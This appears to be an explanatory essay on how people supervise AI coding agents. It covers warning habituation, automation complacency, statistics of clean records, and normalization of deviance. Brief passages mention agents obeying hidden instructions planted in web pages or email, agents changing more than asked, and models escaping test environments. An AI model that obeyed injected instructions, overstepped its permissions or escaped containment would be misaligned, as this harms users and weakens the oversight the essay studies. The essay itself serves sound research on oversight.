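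The game isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's study because the players chose to take part and the commands were different. Still, it suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one. The testers' poor results may therefore have had more to do with attention and expectations than with a lack of knowledge. Looking for danger can also lead people to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

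### Habituation to warnings

Habituation, a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, happens quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-scan study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a security warning and kept falling after that. A related study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same pattern for pictures of ordinary software, though the drop was greater for warnings. They concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works and is not a sign of laziness.

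Those scans covered a short period, but Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days as they looked at warnings (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed in colour, gained a symbol or moved. The researchers mixed in new pictures of software each day to separate a response to repetition from general tiredness. Brain responses and eye movements showed that people paid less attention to repeated warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance.

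The researchers then tested whether people also act less safely. They asked 102 students to install and rate three apps each weekday for three weeks on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules. They saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day.

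Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. By then, those who saw warnings with a constant design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%.

Students could have become less careful because nothing bad had happened when they installed a risky app, which would be a change in belief rather than attention. Both groups had the same experience of the apps, but the rate fell by 32 percentage points with constant warnings and only 11 with changing ones. If the warning design affected only attention, inattention accounts for about two-thirds of the 32-point drop. That estimate is probably too high, because a flashing red warning may also make the risk seem greater.

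Agent users have more reason to habituate than these students did. They may see dozens of prompts a day, and nearly all concern harmless actions, whereas more than a third of the students' warnings listed a risky permission. The students also knew exactly what to look for. But many of the students had little interest in the apps, and a developer may read a prompt more carefully when it affects their own code.

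Habituation also makes it hard to notice when a prompt changes. In an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its message changed. Anthropic's testers were in a similar situation because the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of box as the harmless ones before it.

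### Automation complacency

People can also stop paying attention when there are no prompts. Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely than its reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well and the user has other things to do. Turning off prompts ends habituation to them but leaves complacency in place or makes it worse.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of decades of research, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Agents create this situation because much of their value lies in letting the user do something else. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

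Checking an agent less closely can be reasonable. If it rarely goes wrong and its errors are easy to fix, watching it could take more time than it saves. One interviewee checked the agent's work at first, then stopped once it was doing well. That could be a sensible choice for a draft but a poor one for a customer database, and a user who has stopped checking is less likely to notice when the agent has moved from drafts to the database.

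In an experiment by the same researchers, 36 programmers each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a hidden error but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

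Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Better Python programmers caught more errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it.

One uneventful task may have been enough to make people less watchful. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large, but only six participants contributed to the second figure. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but another study would need to replicate the result before anyone could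 say how quickly vigilance fades.

This experiment measured whether people caught bad code, which they could inspect for as long as they liked. A user watching for a dangerous action has to catch it before it finishes. Dangerous actions are also rarer than coding errors, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists rare events among the situations that automation leaves people least prepared to handle.

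### Do experienced users monitor instead?

Anthropic offers a more reassuring interpretation of its usage data. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns shows that people have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

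This is plausible for some users. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Monitoring could even work better for a long task, because a user who follows the overall direction may notice a misunderstanding they would miss when approving one command at a time.

However, the number of interruptions is a weak measure of monitoring. A user who gets permission prompts can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, while a user without them has to interrupt. Some interruptions by experienced users may therefore replace refusals, in which case total supervision has not increased.

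Turns may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't have to stop for approval. Suppose a new user's turns have 10 actions each and an experienced user's have 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but stop the agent less often per action. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, played down the increase in interruptions under a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

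The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic had Claude classify, these were the most common:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue by themselves | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
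| To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Stopping a dangerous action is not on the list, although some of the corrections may have done so. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% that it had changed more than they asked, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands are less common than misunderstandings, so this doesn't show that developers ignore them. But most interruptions are evidence that people are watching the quality of the work, and a user can do that well and still miss a leaked password.

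Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that people who give agents more autonomy compensate in other ways. They compared autonomy in each activity with how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, and the two rose together in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of any safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions, which would at least let them find a problem afterwards.

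Many developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code did not review its actions as closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of what the agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These self-reports come from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they give little support to the idea that experienced users have replaced approval with equally careful monitoring of actions.

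Monitoring also works only if the user has time to react. A user who stops an agent after ten minutes on the wrong design loses only those ten minutes. But an agent may send an email or delete a folder in less than a second, before the user can interrupt, and no one is likely to watch every step of a 45-minute turn. Even good monitoring therefore protects users better against work that slowly goes wrong than against a single harmful action.

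A variation on the tester experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would have experienced users run an agent on a realistic project without approval prompts, make the agent begin an action that looks harmful but does nothing, and record how many users stopped it in time. They could compare these users with others who were asked to approve the same action. If the first group stopped it at least as often, researchers could reasonably say that those users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

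## What a clean record proves and why people read too much into it

A user who gives an agent more access after three months without noticing any harm is relying on its clean record. That record is evidence of safety, but three months is too short to rule out most of the risks that matter.

### The rule of three

Suppose every day of use has the same chance p of a serious accident, and one day's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of a clean day is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

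(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to other surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give the rule for more than 30 cases. With fewer, its bound is slightly too high. After 10 clean trials, for example, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

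*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new medical imaging dye that doctors have given to 167 patients without any reaction. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times the standard dye's.

Three clean months is only about 60 working days, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 20 on the daily risk of an accident. The user in the earlier break-even example would need a much longer record. Their break-even risk was one accident in 250 days, and ruling that out takes about 750 clean days, or three working years. With other people's losses included, the break-even risk was one in 2,500, which would take 7,500 clean days, or 30 working years, to rule out.

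Suppose 1,000 people each use an agent with a true risk of 1 in 250 per day. About 786 of them will have a clean record after 60 days. If the risk were four times as high, so that the harm from granting access far outweighed the benefit, about 380 would still have a clean record and could not tell from it that their agent was dangerous.

Counting actions instead of days doesn't make the evidence stronger. If the agent takes 50 actions a day, 60 clean days contain 3,000 clean actions, and the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 1,000 per action. But the user takes that risk 50 times a day, so the daily bound is still about 1 in 20.

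A bound can also make people too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds compounds the pessimism. A user might calculate a 5% bound for deleted files, another for leaks and a third for wrongly sent messages, then add them to get 15%. But if none of the three happened in the 60 days, the bound on any of them happening is still 5%.

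### What to expect from the next 750 days

The rule of three gives the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, not the most likely risk. To estimate what will happen next, a user also needs a prior, meaning how likely they thought each level of risk was before they started using the agent.

The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Winkler and colleagues explain that they work as if the person had already seen *a* accidents in *a* + *b* trials. Each clean day adds one to *b*, so after *n* clean days the estimated chance of an accident the next day is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

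Under the uniform prior (a = 1, b = 1), every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean days, the chance that the next m days are all clean is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). When n and m are both 750, this is 751 / 1,501, or about 50%. A user who has just ruled out a risk of 1 in 250 therefore still has about a 50% chance of at least one accident in the next 750 days.

Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5), puts more weight on risks near 0 and 100%. A record with no accidents nearly rules out the high risks, and the chance of an accident in the next 750 days is then about 29%. Statisticians use both priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet the two give quite different estimates after the same clean record.

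Winkler and colleagues argue that neither prior makes sense for rare events, because both put half their weight on risks above 50%. Someone who saw an even chance that an agent would cause a serious accident on most days would never install it. They recommend a prior based on what the person knows. In their example of the new dye, a doctor expects the same 0.15% risk as with the old dye and is 95% sure that the true risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without incident, the doctor's average estimate falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound falls to 0.11%. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%.

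The table below applies this to agents. Two of the users start out expecting an average of one accident in 500 days. One is fairly sure of that figure (a = 1, b = 499). The other thinks most agents are almost harmless and a few are dangerous (a = 0.1, b = 49.9).

| Prior | Daily risk before use | After 60 clean days | After 750 clean days | Chance of an accident in the next 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
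| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 62 | 1 in 752 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 1,502 | 29% |
| Fairly sure of 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 1,250 | 38% |
| Mostly harmless, a few dangerous | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 8,000 | 6% |

The last two users began with the same average and saw the same record, but one now thinks an accident is six times as likely as the other does. The user who thought a few agents were dangerous has more reason to be reassured, because a dangerous agent would probably have caused an accident by then.

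Both of these users put the risk below the break-even level of 1 in 250 before they started, so 60 clean days didn't change their decision. With either of the first two priors, 60 clean days aren't enough to justify access. A short clean record therefore matters much less than what the user believed beforehand. The doctor could base that belief on the old dye, but users can't do the same because there is no published accident rate for agents.

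A user who wants to come out ahead on average doesn't have to wait for 750 clean days, because their expected loss depends on the average estimate of the risk. With the uniform prior, that estimate falls below 1 in 250 after about 250 clean days. The upper bound is more useful to someone who couldn't recover from an accident.

Using the bound everywhere can even make a danger look smaller. James Smith, who co-wrote the paper, found this when his newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 4,333, which would put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With an average estimate based on what the experts knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, a user who assumes the highest plausible rate of false alarms will be too quick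 to dismiss a monitoring tool's first alarm after a quiet year.

### Where the assumptions fail for agents

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, that each day is a separate test of it, and that the user notices every accident. None of these assumptions holds well for agents.

**The model and the tasks change.** If a developer releases a new model every 60 working days, the user never has more than 60 working days of evidence about the current one. The earlier record still has some value if the models are similar, and it may be too pessimistic if the new one is safer, but the user can't tell from the record whether either is true. Similarly, someone who has used an agent to draft documents for 740 days and to manage a database for 10 has very little evidence about how safely it manages databases.

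Suppose a user answers permission prompts for 700 days, then widens the agent's access by switching to bypass mode for 50 days, all without an accident. Based on those 50 days alone, the upper bound on the accident risk in bypass mode is 3/50, or 6% a day. The first 700 days are weaker evidence than they seem because the user may have prevented some accidents by refusing a command.

An agent's mistakes may be about as likely one day as the next, but attacks depend on someone having a reason and a method, and attackers adapt. If an attacker finds a new way to hide instructions in email, the risk could rise overnight for every user whose agent reads email. Years without an attack would therefore be little evidence of how likely one is the next day.

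An agent that works on the same project for a month may meet the same few situations again and again. In that case, 20 working days without a problem are closer to a handful of tests than to 20, and the user has learned little about what the agent would do if the disk were full or a password had expired.

**Some harm goes unnoticed.** If the user notices only a share d of accidents, the bound becomes 3 / (d × n). For someone who notices one in five, 750 apparently clean days give a bound of 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 250, and ruling out the break-even risk would take 3,750 days, or 15 working years. Users may almost never notice a leaked password, in which case a clean record is almost no evidence that passwords are safe.

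Experience may not alert users to these changes. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, 2022) cites several experiments in which people struggled to detect that risks had changed and to adapt. They sometimes relied too much on their first experiences and sometimes on their latest ones.

### How people learn about rare events

Few users are likely to do any of this arithmetic. Most will go by how their own sessions turned out. Granting access is then a decision from experience, a choice based on outcomes a person has met rather than on stated probabilities. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two kinds of decision in an experiment with 100 students in Haifa.

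Half of the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles, with every outcome and its odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons for each pair. Pressing a button drew one outcome from that gamble at random, at no cost, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. They stopped after a median of 15 draws across the two buttons. On average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds.

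One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. These were separate groups of 25, so the figures don't show individuals changing their minds.

What the students happened to see strongly affected their choices. In the group that pressed buttons, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected chose the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, only 6 did. The stakes were tiny (32 points were worth 64 cents), and people may search longer when they could lose their files.

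Hertwig and colleagues explain why rare events are easy to miss in small samples. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance. About 285 will see it exactly twice, the correct rate, and 323 will see it more often. The largest group, 392 people, will see it once or never.

The effect is stronger for rarer events. If 1,000 people each used an agent with a 1 in 250 daily risk of an accident for 60 days, about 786 would see no accident and might conclude there was no risk. The other 214 would see at least one accident in 60 days, which is more than four times the true rate. Even with perfect memory, nobody could work out the true rate from their own record alone.

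Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives a simple condition for when most people will miss an event. The chance that k trials don't include an event of probability p is (1 − p)^k. This is more than one half when

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p).

| Chance per trial | Most people see no accident in | Clean trials needed to rule it out (95%) |
|---|---|---|
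| 1 in 20 | Up to 13 trials | About 60 |
| 1 in 250 | Up to 172 trials | About 750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 690 trials | About 3,000 |

If the risk of an accident is 1 in 250 a day, most users will go about eight working months without one. They would need an accident-free record more than four times as long to rule out a risk that high.

People also seem to use only part of their experience. Erev reports that in a series of contests to predict people's choices, the most successful models assumed that people rely on a small sample of past outcomes. A user who has had three accidents in 750 days, and who decides by recalling 13 of those days at random, has a 95% chance of recalling none of the accidents.

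Small samples could help explain why people tolerate much larger dangers. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, uses the example of Mount Vesuvius. At least three million people live in the area that an eruption destroyed in the Bronze Age, and the authorities have struggled to persuade them to move, even with large incentives. Most residents have never seen a serious eruption, but they also have homes and jobs there, so inexperience is only one possible reason they stay.

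Asking people about a risk may not reveal how they act on it. Erev and Marx point out in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (2023) that people tend to overestimate rare events when asked how likely they are, but behave as if they underestimated them when choosing from experience. One reason may be that the question brings the event to mind. In an earlier study they describe, people judged how likely it was that a car wouldn't start because of its fuel system. Their average estimate rose from 15% to 23% when they saw a list of possible fuel problems. A survey could therefore find that agent users worry about accidents even if they rarely think about them when choosing a setting.

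### Caution after a rare loss

A user may be most careful some time after an accident rather than straight afterwards. In some experiments, caution falls after a rare loss and then rises again, a pattern that Erev calls the "wavy recency effect". In the studies he reviews, people chose 100 times between a safe button and a risky one that had a small chance of an extreme result. Their tendency to avoid the risky button was lowest about three trials after a rare loss and highest 11 to 16 trials after it.

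Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, attribute this to people looking for patterns. Suppose a button has paid −1, −1, −1, +2 over and over, and the last three results were −1. Most people would press it now, although it loses money on average, because they consider only what happened after three losses in the past. This works very well if the pattern is real.

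When losses are random, the same habit can mislead people by making another loss seem less likely after a recent one. Erev gives the example of a gamble that pays 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses 10, for a slight average loss. By the 64th trial, someone whose last three results were all good has about 44 similar moments to learn from, and the gamble looks good to them just under 50% of the time. Someone who had a loss in the last three trials has fewer than five similar moments. Most samples that small contain no further loss, so the gamble looks good to them about 60% of the time.

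This pattern may not apply to someone who leaves bypass mode after an accident. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found that rare losses produced it only when people could also see what the option they hadn't chosen would have paid. A user who switches to permission prompts sees what the agent proposes, but may not learn whether a refused action would have caused harm. A trial in these experiments also takes seconds, and nobody has shown that 11 to 16 trials correspond to 11 to 16 sessions with an agent.

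The wavy pattern also has a competing account. In *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, Spektor and Wulff (2021) reanalysed the choices of 246 people who repeatedly chose between a safe option and two with a small chance of a large loss. Using a model in which each new result shifts a person's running estimate of an option, they measured how much weight each person gave the latest result. About a third relied almost entirely on the last one or two results. Most of the others gave weight to much older results.

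Both groups became much more likely to choose the safe option right after an accident. Among people who relied on recent results, the effect was gone one trial later. In the other group, it had not weakened by the third trial after the accident. When the moderately risky option was taxed, people who relied on recent results averaged 3.1 accidents over the whole task, compared with 1.8 for the other group.

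Researchers still disagree about whether recent results or small random samples better explain these choices. With agents, the disagreement matters most for users who have had an accident. Whether or not the agent has become safer, someone who relies on the last result could return to bypass mode after one good session, while someone who looks for patterns might return a little later and then become cautious again.

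### Sampling error and weighting

People could give rare events too little weight for two reasons. They may never have encountered the event, which is sampling error, or they may have encountered it at its true rate and still given it too little weight in their decision. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig compared these explanations in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), using more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people.

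They found that choices from experience differed from choices with stated odds by an average of 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. When one option was safe and the other risky, as when a user decides between careful and broad access, the difference was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer events. When both options were risky, the difference was at most about 7.5 points.

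Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. When people could decide how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. But a gap averaging 14.8 points remained in studies that reduced or removed sampling error. It also remained in most of the problems Wulff and colleagues could check using only people who had seen each outcome at close to its true rate.

The meta-analysis doesn't report how much of the gap comes from sampling error, and the 14.8 points can't simply be compared with the other averages because the studies used different problems and methods. Comparisons within single studies give a rough estimate. In one study that Hertwig reviews, the gap was 27 points when one group read the true odds, but 7 when that group read the frequencies that other participants had seen. In another, it fell from 31 points to 15 when the researchers made the samples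 match the true odds. By these figures, sampling error accounted for about three-quarters of the gap in the first study and half in the second.

Even that range is uncertain. Wulff and colleagues use a different measure, and by that measure the second study still had a gap of about 19 points or more once the samples matched. They also point out that describing what someone else saw can make a choice trivial. For example, if the sampler never saw a rare prize, the person reading the description chooses between nothing and a sure gain, so everyone takes the gain.

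Evidence on how people weight rare events when choosing from experience is mixed. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people gave these events too little weight, and 14 found that they gave them too much. The results seem to depend on the type of choice. When one option was safe and the other risky, people weighted each outcome roughly by how often they had seen it.

For most agent users, sampling error is probably a bigger problem than giving past accidents the wrong weight. If a serious accident happens once in 1,000 days and someone has used the agent for 60, they have almost certainly never had one, so they have no experience to weigh wrongly. Weighting matters more for minor accidents, such as an unwanted edit, which a regular user may have had several times.

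### Would telling users the odds help?

If people underestimate the risk of accidents because they haven't had one, a developer could tell them the true rate, which should work best before they have much experience. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the timing of a warning matters by having people choose between two buttons. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky one paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15, much like a setting that saves a little time every day but occasionally causes a serious accident.

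Participants pressed one of two buttons 100 times. Some read a warning with the exact odds before they started, while others read it after 50 presses and learned that the risk had been there all along. In the version where everyone could see the results of both buttons, people warned at the start pressed the risky button in 53% of the last 50 trials, compared with 80% for those warned halfway through. Both groups had the same information by then, and the researchers had excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss.

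A rational person would treat the information the same way in either order. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference partly to habit, because people who had been pressing the risky button tended to keep pressing it. But their analysis suggests that the early warning also had a more lasting effect on how people weighed the risk. The difference was similar (46% and 71%) when participants knew they would learn of any loss only at the end, as with a leak that a user discovers months later.

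An early warning isn't always enough. In another version, participants watched the first 50 results before making any choices. Those who had read the warning at the start then pressed the risky button 77% of the time, about as often as those who read it later. A person who hears about the dangers of an agent and then watches a colleague use it safely for weeks may be in a similar position.

Barron and colleagues also describe a similar pattern after a real warning. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a prominent warning on cisapride, a stomach drug. Use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Unlike the experiment, this comparison can't rule out other differences between the groups, such as how much the repeat users needed the drug.

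Stated odds can also lose their effect as people gain experience. In an experiment that Erev describes, people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, knowing the odds. At first, 49% chose the gamble. After five trials in which they saw the results, 65% did. The two options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but people's preferences changed with experience even though they learned nothing new about the odds.

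More caution isn't necessarily better judgment. In the button experiment by Barron and colleagues, the risky button was worth pressing if the chance of losing $15 was below about 1 in 500. The true chance was half that, so people who heeded the early warning earned less on average. Yet when the researchers fully described both options to a new group and asked them to choose one for 100 plays, only 28% chose the risky one. The early warning may therefore have brought people closer to the risk they wanted to take.

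Claude Code's one-time warning about bypass mode is well timed in that it appears while the user is deciding whether to use it. But by then, many users will already have had weeks of uneventful sessions with the agent.

A developer that wanted to tell users the odds of an accident would first have to estimate them. It could pool many users' records, but the estimate might be wrong for a particular user's tasks and out of date after the next model. It would be simpler to tell users what their own record can't rule out, for example that 60 clean days are still consistent with an accident every 20 days on average. The developer could test this message by showing it to a random half of users before they first turn on bypass mode, then comparing how much access the two groups grant over the next few months.

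## Whether normalization of deviance describes agent users

Reading too much into an agent's clean record is a mistake about probability. Several writers on AI think people are also changing their standards for how agents should behave. They call this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to see violations of its own safety standard as normal because nothing has gone wrong. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew.

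### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each joint between sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets had a rubber O-ring to keep hot gas in and a second as a backup. Challenger broke up because gas escaped through one of these joints.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence of decisions that repeated launch after launch. Engineers first treated damage to an O-ring as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and set a numerical limit. When the next flight came back safely, the decision became a precedent. The table applies this sequence to the history compiled by the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

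| Step | What happened with the O-rings |
|---|---|
| Standard | NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas never to touch the rings |
| Anomaly | On the second flight, in November 1981, gas ate 53 thousandths of an inch into a ring |
| Reinterpretation | After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol cited a calculated maximum of 90 thousandths and a laboratory test in which a ring missing 95 thousandths still sealed |
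| Precedent | NASA approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion was possible, and the shuttle returned safely |
| New standard | Later reviews often dismissed erosion because it was within the range of earlier flights |

The reinterpretation was based on real engineering, but the gap between 90 and 95 thousandths of an inch left a margin of only about 5%. The maximum of 90 also assumed that the ring would seal. On a flight in April 1985, one ring never sealed, and gas eroded it by 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The gas also damaged the backup ring.

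Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal flag for a serious safety problem. He then waived it for every later flight. Engineers had concluded that putty in the joint could hold back the low-pressure air used in the pre-launch leak test and hide a bad ring, so the solution was to raise the pressure.

However, NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring. An earlier increase had already raised the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints from 12% to 56%. At the new pressure, the share reached 88%. Mulloy agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that NASA's criteria for flight had risen along with the damage.

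### Following the rules

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with the last flight. Vaughan began her research with a similar view and expected to write about misconduct. In the thirteenth month, she examined three of the most controversial actions described as rule violations in the official report and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules.

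At NASA, for example, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review, though the word sounds like a decision to ignore a rule. NASA's procedures also required engineers to judge whatever risk remained after they had done all they could, so the words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on charts for parts all over the shuttle. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had produced the charts that justified earlier launches.

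Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped the gradual acceptance of damage. First, the warning signs were hard to interpret. Flights without damage followed flights with it, some damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look routine. Second, tight budgets and schedules made safety compromises normal. Third, reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After a cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page analysis named low temperature as a concern. The version that reached the top review was a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

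Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that because staff had followed every procedure, they mistakenly believed they had done everything possible for safety. She found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later.

Vaughan's account seems to fit the years up to early 1985 better than the last few months before the accident. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers of a possible "catastrophe". Vaughan points out that this was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so NASA staff wouldn't have found it alarming. But in the same memo, quoted by the Commission, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" He later testified that he had thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals,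 but had not told the right people.

Some insiders did see the danger. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." But the Commission found that those who approved the launch didn't know about the Thiokol engineers' continuing opposition, so his objection doesn't show that they were gambling.

### Rehberger's argument about AI

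In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is trying to redirect them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies let the models do more and check them less. Rehberger says organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

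Willison agreed. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused a costly, widely reported loss. Surfing Complexity's *Green is the color of complacency* (2024) argues that, in organisations generally, everyone can see a problem when serious incidents are frequent, but deciding whether to spend more on safety is hard in quiet periods.

These arguments describe a real mistake, but it differs from NASA's. NASA's engineers saw damage to the O-rings and explained it away. A company that has never seen an attack is inferring too much from a clean record, which it can do without changing its standards.

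The argument fits Vaughan's account better if the company has seen warning signs. Suppose that in testing, an agent follows a hidden instruction in a web page, and the company releases it anyway because the instruction was harmless. Later, the agent follows a hidden instruction to open a private file but sends nothing out. If the company accepts this too because it resembles the earlier case, its standard has moved from requiring that the agent ignore instructions from strangers to requiring only that it hasn't leaked anything yet.

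Willison also summarises Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". That is closer to Feynman's view than to Vaughan's, because she found that people at NASA had followed the protocols. The difference affects what might help, because a warning could deter someone who knows they are taking a chance. A team that has analysed the problem, completed its checklist and sincerely believes the agent is safe would benefit less from a warning and needs someone to question its analysis.

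Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, extended Rehberger's term to AI labs after models had escaped test environments. Labs are organisations with procedures and engineers, so they resemble NASA more than a home user does. But an escape alone doesn't show normalization, because it could also come from an unnoticed configuration error. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know whether the lab had seen smaller escapes before and what it had decided about them.

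### What a lone user lacks

Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that normalization of deviance is an organisational phenomenon. She has also applied it more widely, for example to social work agencies that come to accept signs of abuse in foster families. She compares it with the end of a relationship, in which one partner misses warning signs because they are mixed, weak or routine. But she attributes the process to social forces, and a person using an agent alone is exposed to fewer of them.

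An individual user often has no standard to depart from. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only on isolated machines, but many users may never have adopted that standard. People who have let an agent act without approval since their first week have not gradually moved away from a stricter practice.

A lone user also has nobody like Boisjoly to object and usually keeps no record of the agent's odd behaviour. NASA engineers had to write down why a damaged ring was acceptable, so Vaughan could later follow their reasoning through more than 122,000 pages of documents. A user who clicks "allow" doesn't write down a reason and may not have thought about the decision.

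Much of what people call normalization of deviance among individual users is probably just habituation or convenience. The growing use of allow-rules and bypass mode is consistent with both, and it can't show whether users ever saw a warning sign and accepted it.

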